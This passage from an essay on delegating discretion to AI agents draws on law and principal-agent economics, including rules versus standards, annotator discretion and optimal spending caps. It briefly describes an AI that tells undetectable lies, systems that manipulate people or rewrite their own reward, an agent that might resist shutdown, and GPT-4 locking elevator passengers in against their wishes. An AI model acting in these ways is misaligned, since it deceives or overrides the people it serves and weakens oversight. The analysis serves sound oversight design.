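The instruction also leaves open some choices that someone other than the user has forbidden. The user didn't forbid fake reviews, but consumer law or the platform's terms may. If they do, the agent has no discretion to post fake reviews, even if doing so would help it reach the target.

Whether the agent has the final say depends partly on how quickly anyone notices its decisions. The user can lower a price that the agent set too high, but cannot recover money it has already spent on advertising. If the agent can spend its advertising budget before the user looks, it has the final say over that budget in practice, even if no one meant to give it that authority.

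### Rules and standards

The user could have allotted this discretion differently, for example by writing "spend no more than $5,000 on advertising" or "spend a sensible amount on advertising". Lawyers call the first kind of command a rule and the second a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Whoever writes a rule decides what it requires before anyone acts, while whoever writes a standard leaves much of that decision to the person who has to follow it and to anyone who later judges what that person did.

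Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out the right limit in advance. Standards usually cost more to use, because each driver and each court has to work out what counts as excessive. Suppose a rule costs $100 to write and $1 each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs $10 to write and $4 to apply. The standard is cheaper overall if it is applied fewer than 30 times, and the rule is cheaper beyond that. This favors rules for situations that come up often. A developer whose agent makes thousands of purchases a day has more reason to write a rule about confirming them than someone sending an agent on a single errand.

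Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to do what a command requires if they can easily find out what that is. This is another advantage of a rule over a standard whose content will become clear only after they have acted.

People often complain that rules fit individual cases badly. A $20 limit on groceries would block a $21 order that the shopper would happily pay for and allow a $19 order when the same food was available for $10. Kaplow separates this problem from the choice between rules and standards, since a rule can be complex, with a list of exceptions, and a standard can be applied crudely. Rules fit badly mostly because the people who write them keep them simple to save effort.

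AI agents make standards easier to apply. A language model can read "spend a sensible amount" and choose a figure in seconds. But it may choose one that the author would have rejected, and the author may not find out until the money has been spent.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The highest of these laws forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A previous passenger had told GPT-4 that the city was in a strict lockdown over a deadly virus. When a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and locked the couple in for their own safety. After hearing that some time had passed, it let them out because it judged that keeping them there would now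 do more harm than good. Asimov's law doesn't specify whether confinement counts as harm or how to compare it with a risk of infection, so GPT-4 had to decide both.

They then measured how much models differ in interpreting the same text. They rewrote 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic had published for Claude as requirements on a response, such as "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five openly available models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 requirements, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For the requirement to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in more than 85 percent of conversations.

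These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement, because one dissenter among five models is enough for a case to count as disagreement. If each model independently departed from the usual answer 13 percent of the time, about half the cases would show some disagreement. Some of the dissents are probably also mistakes. But 85 percent is hard to explain that way, and most of the requirements are very loose standards. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) similarly connects disagreement among models to conflicts and missing detail in developers' published guidance.

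He and colleagues tried two ways to reduce room for interpretation, both borrowed from law. One was to revise a requirement's text until different readers agreed more often about what it meant, much as a government agency issues detailed regulations under a vague statute. The other was to keep the text and tell every model how to read it, for instance narrowly, by its words, or broadly, by its purpose. Both made judgments more consistent. On the five most disputed requirements, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no such reading instructions.

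Consistency is useful, but five models can agree on a reading that the author would reject. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests relying on precedent instead, so that past applications of a principle accumulate and new ones must fit with them. That would let a developer start with a standard and add detail only as cases arise.

### Choices made before the agent acts

By the time a user writes a request, other people have already exercised a good deal of discretion over how the agent will behave. When training relies on comparing responses, the annotators who pick the better one usually have limited instructions. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "alignment discretion" for the latitude that annotators, human or software, have in these judgments.

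Anthropic explained that in one annotation project it largely let its workers "use their own intuitions to define" helpfulness and harmfulness. OpenAI chose its annotators partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers. A company can therefore influence thousands of judgments by choosing who makes them, without writing down any principles.

Some developers give a model written principles and have it compare responses. This moves the discretion but doesn't remove it. According to Anthropic's description of an early version of this method, the model draws one principle at random for each comparison. If honesty and kindness favor different responses, the draw can determine which one is chosen.

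Buyl and colleagues find where annotators need discretion by checking each pair of responses against a list of principles, one principle at a time. The principles are in consensus if at least one favors a response and none favors the other. They conflict if two of them favor different responses. The principles are indifferent if none favors either response. Suppose someone describes a symptom, and one response recommends an aspirin while the other recommends seeing a doctor. "Be helpful" may favor the aspirin and "refer to experts" the doctor, so the annotator has to decide which principle matters more. When the principles are indifferent, the annotator can still choose, but the principles don't explain the choice.

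Adding principles doesn't necessarily reduce annotators' discretion. A new principle may settle pairs of responses that the others didn't, but it may also conflict with them on pairs they had settled. More specific principles conflict less but apply to fewer pairs.

The researchers applied this test to two public collections of human judgments: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, with 2,354 test pairs, and PKU-SafeRLHF, with 16,422. They used 21 principles, including "The AI should not endorse torture, slavery, or cruelty." OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which response in each pair each principle favored, if any. The principles conflicted on 15 to 20 percent of pairs. On the rest, they agreed or favored neither response.

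"Discretion arbitrariness" is the share of consensus pairs on which an annotator picks the response that the principles disfavor. A coin toss would score 50 percent. The human annotators scored 28.9 percent on the Anthropic collection and 14.4 percent on the other.

"Arbitrary" is too strong for this result. The annotators had never seen the list of 21 principles, which the researchers chose afterwards because neither collection came with a complete list. A consensus can also rest on one principle, if the other 20 favor neither response. An annotator who went against the consensus may have had a good reason that was not on the list. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that a choice between two responses may rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons, and the label doesn't show which. GPT-4o may also have misjudged which response a principle favored. The figure shows that the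 list predicts the annotators' choices imperfectly, and some unknown part of the mismatch is due to carelessness or whim.

Buyl and colleagues take the pairs on which principles conflict and count how often an annotator sides with each principle against each of the others. They turn these counts into priority scores, much as chess ratings summarize wins and losses. If one principle scores one point above another, the annotator should side with it in about 73 percent of the conflicts between the two. On the Anthropic collection, human annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle won all its conflicts. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech came near the bottom, understandably, since Anthropic collected the data to reduce harm.

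Discretion discrepancy, calculated from the same scores, measures how closely a model follows human priorities. It is the share of pairs of principles that the model and the human annotators rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 0 percent, and unrelated rankings would give about 50 percent. The 21 principles form 210 pairs, so a discrepancy of 14.3 percent means that about 30 pairs are ranked in opposite orders.

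The table gives both measures as percentages and labels the Anthropic collection HH and the other PKU. Reward models are trained to predict the annotators' choices.

| Judge | Against consensus, HH | Against consensus, PKU | Discrepancy, HH | Discrepancy, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9 | 14.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9 | 13.1 | 20.5 | 16.1 |
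| Llama-3 before reward training | 66.1 | 48.2 | 69.0 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3 after reward training | 67.3 | 50.3 | 71.2 | 51.9 |
| Mistral before reward training | 8.0 | 58.7 | 39.1 | 42.3 |
| Mistral after reward training | 9.1 | 60.1 | 43.9 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 7.7 | 52.8 | 16.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 6.9 | 36.6 | 22.2 |

The two reward models learned the annotators' priorities fairly well. They were closer to the general human preference than PKU's separate human labels for helpfulness and safety were. The priorities behind those labels differed from the general preference by 25.6 and 32.1 percent, respectively.

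The language models that trained on those rewards did not pick up the same priorities. Llama-3's discrepancy was 69.0 percent before training and 71.2 percent after, a difference well within the margin of error, and Mistral moved slightly further from the annotators on both collections. Buyl and colleagues conclude that carrying human discretion over from a reward model to a language model remains an unsolved problem. (Their text also reports that Llama-3 and Mistral went against the consensus more than half the time, but their own figures show Mistral doing so on only one of the two collections.)

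This conclusion needs some caution. Llama-3 and Mistral were small, with about 8 and 7 billion parameters, and even the large commercial models in the study date from 2024. GPT-4o went against the consensus on less than 1 percent of pairs, but this is weak evidence because GPT-4o had supplied the judgments that defined the consensus. The researchers also tested the language models by asking which of two responses was better, whereas training had rewarded them for writing good responses. A model could therefore have learned to write as the annotators preferred without getting better at comparing responses.

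### Discretion in what a model writes

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, builds a general argument from this difference between writing and comparing. Even a perfectly clear principle can leave open which facts of a case matter, how broadly it applies and how much weight it has against other principles. Someone has to settle these questions before the principle has any effect. Razeghi draws on the idea from hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, that people work out what a text requires partly by considering the case in front of them.

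A model that receives an unclear request can ask a question, give a tentative answer, refuse, or offer something more limited. Each of these is a way of applying its principles. A test that uses a fixed pair of responses may include none of the responses the model would have given. It also can't capture how a choice early in a conversation affects later ones.

Razeghi limits the possible error using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources assign to any set of responses. If each response has a harm score between 0 and 1, average harm in the test and in use can differ by no more than this distance. Suppose a model asks a clarifying question 30 percent of the time in use, the test responses never do, and the two sources otherwise match as closely as possible. The distance is then 0.3, so the test could understate or overstate average harm by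 up to 0.3. A small distance guarantees that the test estimates average harm closely, but the estimate may also be close when the distance is large.

The paper offers no new measurements, and its argument can lead to overly broad conclusions if we confuse interpretation with discretion. Someone who applies "don't help with illegal activities" to a request for help with a burglary has to understand both the principle and the request, but has no real choice about what the principle requires. Even if every case involves interpretation, there is discretion only when a sound interpretation leaves more than one option open.

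### Whether a machine can have discretion at all

Many lawyers have denied that software exercises any judgment, and Kolt collects several examples. Joseph Sommer wrote in 2000 that a programmed machine "simply responds to its internal programming and external parameters", and Deborah DeMott compared software agents to typewriters, calculators and fax machines in 2006. The modern version of the objection is that a trained model's output follows from its weights (the numbers fixed by training), its input and perhaps some random numbers. If these cause everything the model does, it seems to have nothing left to choose.

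Kolt replies that such descriptions are out of date because AI agents can now deceive and manipulate people. This doesn't fully answer the objection, since a machine's programming could lead it to deceive people.

A better reply is that discretion depends on what the standards settle, whatever causes the choice. The sergeant's choice of five men presumably has causes in his brain, and a good enough neuroscientist might predict it, but the lieutenant still left the choice to him. Two shopping agents with different weights may choose different shops for the same order and both comply fully with the request. The weights explain why each agent chose its shop, but they don't make the other shop a wrong answer. This would still be true if the randomness were removed and each agent always made the same choice.

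This reply seems to attribute discretion too widely. A vending machine may hold the same drink in two rows and always empty the left one first. The buyer's request doesn't specify a row, yet it would be odd to say the machine has discretion. The natural explanation is that the designer chose the left row, so any discretion was the designer's. With a language model, often nobody has made the particular choice. No one at OpenAI decided that Operator should switch from Mercato to Instacart that afternoon. Operator switched while processing the facts of Fowler's errand, which no designer had seen.

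That is enough for discretion in the sense that matters when someone delegates a task. It doesn't require consciousness or make the agent responsible for the result. Buyl and colleagues warn that words such as "act" can mislead when applied to systems that turn inputs into outputs by statistical pattern matching. Someone who thinks only a being with reasons of its own can hold discretion could say instead that the choice was left open and the model's output settled it. The principal would face the same practical problem under either description.

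A habit from training is also different from a standard. Suppose an agent always chooses the shop with the fastest delivery, though nobody has told it to. If it chose a slower shop tomorrow, it would surprise its developer but break no instruction. If the developer liked the habit and made it a requirement, the agent might behave exactly as before, but it would no longer have discretion over which shop to use.

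## What the economics of principals and agents explains

How much discretion a principal should give an agent depends partly on what the agent would do with it. Economists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly for employees, managers and contractors. People delegate because the agent has time, skill or information that they lack, but this also makes it hard for them to tell whether the agent has done the job well.

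### Differing goals and missing information

In a principal-agent problem, the agent typically wants something different from the principal and knows something the principal doesn't. Economists call it hidden information when a job applicant knows more than the employer about his own abilities, and hidden action when the employer can't see how carefully he works after hiring him. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, lists the further difficulty that both sides may know what happened but be unable to prove it to a court.

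The resulting losses are agency costs. Kolt explains that they include both the harm that comes from the agent's different goals and what the principal spends on structuring and monitoring the agent's work. Fowler's unwanted $31.43 purchase was a cost of the first kind. He could have prevented it by watching every click, but then there would have been little point in having the agent buy the eggs. A sensible principal tries to keep the total low, which usually means tolerating some bad behavior because preventing it would cost more.

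Differing goals need not cause trouble if the principal can see everything the agent sees and does, because a contract could then reward exactly the right actions. But even an agent who shares the principal's goals can do the wrong thing if the two have different information. LaCroix concludes that, among humans, conflicting incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem.

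The owner of a shop can charge the manager a fixed sum and let him keep all the profit. The manager then profits from running the shop well, so the owner needn't watch him. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that this works when the agent has enough money and doesn't mind the risk. Most human agents don't meet both conditions, and an AI agent has no money of its own.

### Rewarding what can be measured

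*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows why a fixed wage can be better than paying for measured performance, even when the measure is accurate and the worker responds strongly to money. Pay affects how people divide their attention among their duties as well as how hard they work. The paper's leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

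In their model of a home renovation, the homeowner cares about finishing on time, which is easy to measure, and about courtesy and attention to detail, which are not. Suppose the contractor will willingly work ten hours for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides them. If he puts x hours into care and y into speed, the job is worth √(xy) to the homeowner. With a fixed fee, the homeowner can ask for five hours of each and get a value of 5. If the homeowner adds a tiny bonus for speed, the contractor puts all his time into speed and the value falls to zero, even if the bonus makes him work longer.

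The result is this extreme because the contractor finds an hour of care exactly as burdensome as an hour of speed, and because a job done without care is worthless. In less extreme cases some bonus is worth paying, but the harder the competing duties are to measure, the smaller it should be. If work on one duty makes another easier, as teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, rewarding the measurable one does less harm and may do good.

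Employers have tools other than pay. They can forbid activities that compete for a worker's attention, which Holmstrom and Milgrom treat as a substitute for rewarding the work. An employer can let a salesperson on commission run a few personal errands during the day, while a bureaucrat on a fixed wage needs stricter rules. Employers can also put the easily measured tasks into one job, with strong incentives, and the rest into another.

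Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to reward functions. Consideration for other drivers is hard to reward in a self-driving car, so it may be better to reward speed less strongly than the designer could. Sometimes the designer should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether. Otherwise the agent could improve the rewarded outcomes at the expense of the unrewarded ones, as it did in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model when it raised x by draining y.

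The fixed wage is difficult to copy, though. It works for the contractor because he does decent work without a bonus and follows instructions about how to divide his time. The boat-racing agent did neither at the start, and it would have had nothing to learn from without a score. A language model that has learned from human writing is closer to the contractor, so its developer has more room to reward it lightly. Splitting up the work is easier to apply to AI agents. One agent can speed up a program while automatic tests check the result, and a person can separately judge whether the code is still readable.

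### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Every incomplete contract needs some way to settle what it doesn't cover. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish the specific rights that a contract assigns from residual rights, which cover everything else. They define owning something as holding the residual rights to it. In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a certain number of copies of a book, then learns that another print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention another run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether to do one.

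Ownership of the press affects how the publisher and the printer share the gain from a second run, and therefore how each prepares for it. Grossman and Hart assume that the two will reach an efficient deal once the situation is clear, since the publisher can offer the printer money for the run. But suppose publicity costing $6,000 would add $10,000 to the profit from a second run. If the printer owns the press and bargains for half of the extra profit, the publisher gets back only $5,000 and won't pay for the publicity. If the publisher owns the press, the publicity is worth paying for, but the printer has less reason to put effort into a business that someone else controls. Control should therefore go to the party whose preparation matters more.

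For AI agents, the most useful part of this theory is its starting point, that a contract's silence doesn't give the person who operates the press the right to order a second run. Likewise, when Fowler left payment out of his request, the decision about his money stayed with him, except to the extent that the errand implied permission to spend it. The theory can't determine how much permission an errand implies, which is a question for agency law.

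The argument for moving control to the agent is much weaker for an AI system, since it doesn't need the promise of a share in future returns before it will prepare for a task. The people around it still need that promise. A company may invest too little in reorganizing its work around a developer's agent if the developer keeps the right to alter or withdraw the model.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use "property rights" differently for an AI system. An owner's reward is the profit from the whole business, so they suggest rewarding a system partly for the broader results its task contributes to. A program that labels photographs on a social network might be rewarded for the size of the network, advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. They point to a Google system that labeled Black people as gorillas, an error that probably hurt the company on all such measures. A reward for correct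 labels alone could easily treat that error as no worse than any other. But these broader results are proxies too, and a system could raise advertising revenue in ways its owner would hate. The results also change slowly and have many causes, so it would be hard to learn from them which label was wrong.

### The right to decide and actual control

People who have the right to make a decision often have little control over it. Shareholders have limited control over directors, who may defer to executives, who approve projects that their divisions put forward. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A better-informed agent can gain real authority because a principal who doesn't know enough to choose well will usually accept the agent's recommendation.

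In their model, several projects look alike until someone investigates them, and at least one would be a serious mistake. The principal finds out which is best with probability E and the agent finds out with probability e. An informed principal picks her own favorite, worth B. If only the agent is informed, she accepts his favorite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α measures how well his interests fit hers. Before the cost of investigating, she can therefore expect

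EB + (1 − E)eαB.

An agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. Suppose the principal's preferred project is worth 100 to her (B), any other outcome is worth nothing, and the agent's chance of being informed (e) is one minus hers (E). If the agent prefers the same project as she does 90 percent of the time (α = 0.9), a principal who is informed 20 percent of the time can expect 77.6. Raising her chance of being informed to 40 percent lowers this to 72.4, even if the extra checking takes no effort. If they prefer the same project only 60 percent of the time, the same change raises her expected payoff from 58.4 to 61.6. Checking up on an agent whose interests are close to the principal's can therefore hurt her, because the control she gains is worth less to her than the information he no longer finds.

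The agent also gains real authority when the principal has too many subordinates to look into each one's proposals, or when a decision is too urgent for the principal to do so. If several superiors must all agree before intervening, the agent is more likely to get his way.

OpenAI's confirmation rule was supposed to leave the decision to buy with the user. For the eggs, it would have given the user real authority, because anyone can look at a $31.43 charge and refuse it. A user whose agent has compared 300 suppliers and asks for approval to sign with one has less real authority, because only the agent has the information needed to refuse sensibly. More confirmation requests may make things worse if the user no longer has time to read them.

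In the model, it makes sense for the principal to accept the agent's recommendation because the agent's preferred option never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. That assumption is doubtful for an AI agent that might have misunderstood the task. Aghion and Tirole mention a case in which one possible proposal would harm the principal. If she can check the agent's evidence, she can refuse to approve any proposal until the agent has shown that it isn't the harmful one. The agent's own summary is not enough evidence. For example, Operator reported a total of $19.68, and Fowler would have needed to see the actual checkout figures to check it.

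A principal can also choose an arrangement between full delegation and prior approval, in which the agent acts first and she can reverse its decision at a cost. She reverses it only when the harm is larger than that cost. This suits an agent that moves emails to a folder from which the user can recover them, but not one that deletes them permanently.

The discouragement effect is harder to apply to AI agents. A shopping agent won't search less carefully because its user rejected an earlier suggestion, unless its training has produced that tendency. For most current agents, the main drawback of closer supervision is probably that it takes up the user's time.

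### How much discretion to give

Economists have a standard model of how tightly a principal should limit an agent who knows more than the principal but has somewhat different goals. In this model, the principal cannot pay the agent to behave differently and can only decide which actions to allow. Bengt Holmstrom introduced the problem in the 1970s, and Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano extended the analysis in 1991.

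Suppose an agent is buying advertising for a principal. The best amount for the principal, θ, depends on market conditions that the agent knows and the principal doesn't. θ is measured in units of $10,000 and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the agent spends a, the principal's loss is (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent always prefers to spend θ + b, which is b more than is best for the principal.

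With full discretion, the agent overspends by b every time and the loss is b². With no discretion, the principal has to fix the amount in advance. The best choice is 1/2, and the average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

The principal can also set a cap, c. The agent then spends θ + b when this is below the cap and c when it isn't. The cap starts to restrict the agent when θ reaches c − b, so the average loss is b² below that point and (c − θ)² above it:

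L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with θ running from c − b to 1.

Working out the integral gives

L(c) = b²c − 2b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3.

The slope of this function, b² − (1 − c)², is negative when c is below 1 − b and zero at c = 1 − b, so the best cap is 1 − b. Substituting it into the formula gives a loss of b² − 4b³/3. The derivation holds for b up to 1/2.

This cap restricts the agent whenever θ is between 1 − 2b and 1. If the principal knew only that θ was in that range, she would choose the midpoint, 1 − b, so the best cap is 1 − b. A minimum amount would not help, because this agent never wants to spend too little.

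| Divergence b | Best cap | Loss, full discretion | Loss, no discretion | Loss, best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

An agent that always wants to overspend by $3,000 has b = 0.3. For the principal, fixing the amount is slightly better than trusting the agent completely, but a cap of $7,000 is much better than either, with a loss about 35 percent below that of a fixed amount. Under the cap, the agent still overspends by the full $3,000 in 40 percent of cases and spends too little in the busiest markets. The principal accepts these errors because the cap still lets it benefit from the agent's knowledge.

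Discretion should therefore shrink as goals diverge, but it should seldom disappear. In this example it disappears only when the agent wants to overspend by $5,000, half the range. The size of the range matters as much as the size of the bias. If the best amount could be anything up to $20,000, the same $3,000 bias would be only 15% of the range, and the best cap would be $17,000.

The exact formula requires a known, constant bias and an agent that knows θ perfectly. Melumad and Shibano found that a continuous range of permitted actions remains best if the bias doesn't change too much with circumstances, but that the principal does better to allow only two actions if it changes a great deal.

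### An agent without a wage

A human manager might overspend because a big budget brings prestige. An AI agent has no career or wage, and its developer had a large part in shaping whatever goals it has. LaCroix regards this as a key difference from the human case, because an AI system has no values of its own until someone programs an objective into it. On this view, conflict between principal and agent comes from gaps and errors in that objective.

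Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that the relationship looks cooperative, because the designer and the system share a goal in principle, but they argue that the system acts on the reward it was given. When that reward differs from what people want, each side may do well by its own measure at the other's expense. They call such a system "weakly strategic". A "strongly strategic" system would also manipulate people, alter its hardware or rewrite its own reward.

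This reply is enough to justify using the delegation model, which needs only an agent whose choices differ from the principal's in a regular way. The best cap is $7,000 whether the overspending comes from vanity or from a badly designed reward. But some of these systems aren't strategic in the economic sense, which requires anticipating what others will do. The boat that circled the lagoon didn't anticipate its designers' actions. Results that depend on anticipation, such as the discouraged agent's decision to stop investigating, don't follow from a faulty reward alone. They would apply to a system that predicted its overseers' reactions and acted on those predictions.

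The remedies differ too. An employer who discovers that an employee is biased has to restrict him, replace him or pay him to change, while a developer can retrain the model. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that this advantage might not last, because a strongly strategic system might need some inducement to accept a new reward, much as people who want to change a contract usually have to offer the other party something in return. They suggest designing the first reward with later changes in mind.

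### When the divergence is unknown

A developer who knew exactly how an agent's goals differed from a user's could correct much of the difference. More realistically, nobody knows this difference, b. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the classic models for assuming that the principal knows it.

The advertising example can be adapted to show what changes. If b is uncertain but never larger than the cap, the same calculation gives a best cap of

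c = 1 − √(average of b²).

Suppose the agent is equally likely to want to overspend by $1,000 or by $5,000. The average is still $3,000, but the best cap falls from $7,000 to about $6,400. The harm from an error grows faster than its size, so the possible large bias affects the best cap more than the possible small one. Laussel and Long (2019) find a similar effect in a model where voters limit what a politician may do. The less the voters know about the politician's leanings, the tighter the limits should be.

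Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, shows that a principal who dislikes large errors strongly enough does best to set a single cap for every type of agent. Offering several sets of limits to learn the agent's bias from its choice isn't worthwhile in that case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider learning about an AI system from how willing it is to ask for human input. A badly aligned system loses more, by its own measure, when it is overruled, so it should be more reluctant to ask. But counting questions would not be enough, because a badly aligned system could ask about unimportant matters and keep quiet about the rest.

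In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a decision maker who cannot tell whether an AI system is trying to help or harm. Their example is a risky medical treatment that helps 40 percent of patients. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it doesn't, and treating nobody is worth 0. The decision maker lets the AI see one further trait, which splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent, and asks the AI how that trait relates to whether the treatment helps.

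Suppose the trait identifies exactly the 40 percent who need treatment. An honest AI would report this, and the average payoff would be 0.4. A hostile one could report that two-thirds of the other 60 percent need treatment and that nobody in the 40 percent does. This matches the known share of people who need treatment, so nobody would detect the lie. The decision maker would treat the entire 60 percent, none of whom need it, and the payoff would be −0.6. Checking the AI's statements against existing data is therefore not enough to keep it honest.

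Their remedy is to limit the share of cases that the AI can influence. Suppose only 25 percent of patients need treatment, and the AI sees only a trait that 1 percent of them have. It might wrongly get that 1 percent treated, but not the other 99 percent, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, which contradicts the known total. This protection fails when half of all patients need treatment, since the AI can then plausibly recommend treating either group. Limits on influence work best when the decision maker already has a fairly good idea of what to do.

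A company could apply the same principle by letting a new agent settle only one rare type of refund. This limits how many decisions the agent can get wrong, whereas the advertising cap limits the size of each error. Fudenberg and Liang's worst case is very pessimistic for an ordinary shopping agent, because it assumes an AI that knows the truth and picks the most damaging lie that will be accepted. It is meant to bound the damage, and a limit that holds against such an agent also holds against one that is merely confused.

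Herrmann and colleagues ask when delegation is worthwhile given an agent's accuracy, its alignment and its reach, meaning the options and problems it can access. They first consider a principal who is willing to delegate any decision. This requires nearly perfect alignment. Roughly, if the principal learned exactly what the agent believed and valued, she would have to agree with its preferences between any two actions. Otherwise, she would do better to make at least one decision herself.

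Delegating a particular kind of decision demands much less. In one of their examples, the principal thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain and may buy a bet that pays $1 if it rains. The agent is badly underconfident. It puts the chance of rain at 60 percent when it will rain and 40 percent when it won't. If the bet costs 50 cents, the principal expects to break even on her own, but the agent will buy only when it is going to rain, for an average gain of 25 cents. At 90 cents the agent never buys, though she would want it to if she knew its estimate was 60 percent, since that means it will rain. Delegating this bet never leaves her worse off, whatever its price, even though the agent's judgment is faulty.

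An agent's wider range of options can outweigh a difference between its values and its principal's. People pay financial advisers despite disliking the fees, because an adviser who earns 7 percent and keeps 1 leaves them better off than earning 4 percent on their own. But an agent with more options may also get into situations its principal would never have faced, such as a high-stakes automated negotiation. The principal then has to compare how well the agent would handle its problems with how well she would handle her own, which are different and perhaps easier.

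These results assume that both parties have consistent beliefs and preferences and choose whatever they expect to be best. Herrmann and colleagues admit that this is rarely true, especially of neural networks. They regard their demanding condition for unlimited delegation as a lower bound, because opaque and inconsistent systems would be harder to trust. That seems right, but for a specific task, a company may be able to do without much of this theory by measuring how the agent performs on a large sample of similar cases.

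### Incentives, monitoring and penalties

Principals usually control human agents by rewarding them, watching them and punishing misconduct. Kolt argues that all three methods may fail with AI agents.

A share of the profits won't motivate an agent that doesn't care about money. A developer could try to make it care, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would artificially create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to solve. Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive may put personal gain ahead of the shareholders, but a customer service agent that misstates the company's policy may do so because it can't handle an unfamiliar question.

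This objection is strong against performance pay but weaker against the other economic results. Training rewards are not wages, yet rewarding only what is measurable can distort a model's behavior as it distorts a teacher's. Limits on discretion also reduce the losses caused by incompetence. Suppose the advertising agent doesn't want to overspend but misjudges the market by $3,000, equally often in each direction. If software raises any choice below $3,000 to $3,000 and lowers any choice above $7,000 to $7,000, the average loss falls from 0.09 to 0.054. This is the same reduction as for the biased agent, which needed only a maximum.

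Monitoring is difficult because AI agents can act quickly and in large numbers, and because some of their work is hard to judge even afterwards. People may be unable to tell whether an online shop's agent made a good business decision or was lucky. Kolt also cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who point out that people are expected to supervise systems designed to outperform them. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they may share the same weaknesses, and people may become too trusting once a monitor is in place.

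In some ways, though, AI agents are easier to observe than employees. Kolt points out that developers can have them keep detailed records of everything they do, read their intermediate reasoning and run experiments on them that would be impossible with people. An employer can't, for example, put an employee through the same situation a thousand times to see how often he makes a particular choice. Records make it easier to find out what an agent did, but someone still has to judge whether it was a good idea.

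Penalties raise similar problems to rewards. Fines, prison and disgrace deter people who value money, freedom and reputation. If an AI agent were given a desire for freedom so that its principal could threaten to take that freedom away, the agent might resist being switched off. Switching an agent off is a remedy, but an expensive one if a business depends on the agent. The companies that build and use agents do respond to fines and bad publicity, so penalties can still affect an agent's behavior through the people who train it and set its limits.

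### Several principals at once

The models so far have one principal, but most AI agents have at least two, a user and a developer. Suppose the user's ideal advertising budget is θ and the developer, which earns money from the advertising, would prefer θ + 0.4. No agent can match both. An agent that serves the user perfectly leaves the developer with a squared loss of 0.16. An agent that aims for the midpoint gives each of them a loss of 0.04, which halves their combined loss, but it exceeds the user's ideal budget by $2,000 every time. Whether this agent counts as well aligned depends on whose loss is measured.

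A ranking of principals determines whose instruction the agent follows when two of them conflict, but not how much weight it should give each one's interests when neither has given an instruction. Divided control can also leave the agent with more real authority, for example when its superiors have to agree before they can intervene. The user and the developer may each assume that the other is watching for misconduct.

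Kolt considers a company whose agents act for both the buyer and the seller in a sale, one trying to lower the price and the other to raise it. Human agents with conflicting obligations can sometimes ask all their principals for consent, but a system with millions of users cannot practically do this. Kolt argues that agents should serve a wider range of interests than the user's alone, partly because an agent devoted to one person may harm everyone else. But each added interest makes it less clear what the agent should do, and harder for any one principal to show that the agent did the wrong thing.

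LaCroix treats the choice of principals as a separate source of misalignment, alongside faulty objectives and missing information. Fixing one need not fix the others, so a system can have a precise objective and open records and still serve one group at the expense of another. LaCroix's example is predictive policing, in which software trained on past arrests helps decide where police look for crime. Arrest records are a poor proxy for crime, and the communities most affected have the least ability to correct the system. LaCroix would count these communities among the principals. They are not principals in the ordinary sense, since nobody is acting on their behalf, and a police department that set the software's limits to minimize its own losses would have no reason to include the communities' losses.

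## How agency law reads incomplete instructions

Courts have worked for centuries on how much permission an errand implies. Their answers make up the common law of agency, which applies when one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control.

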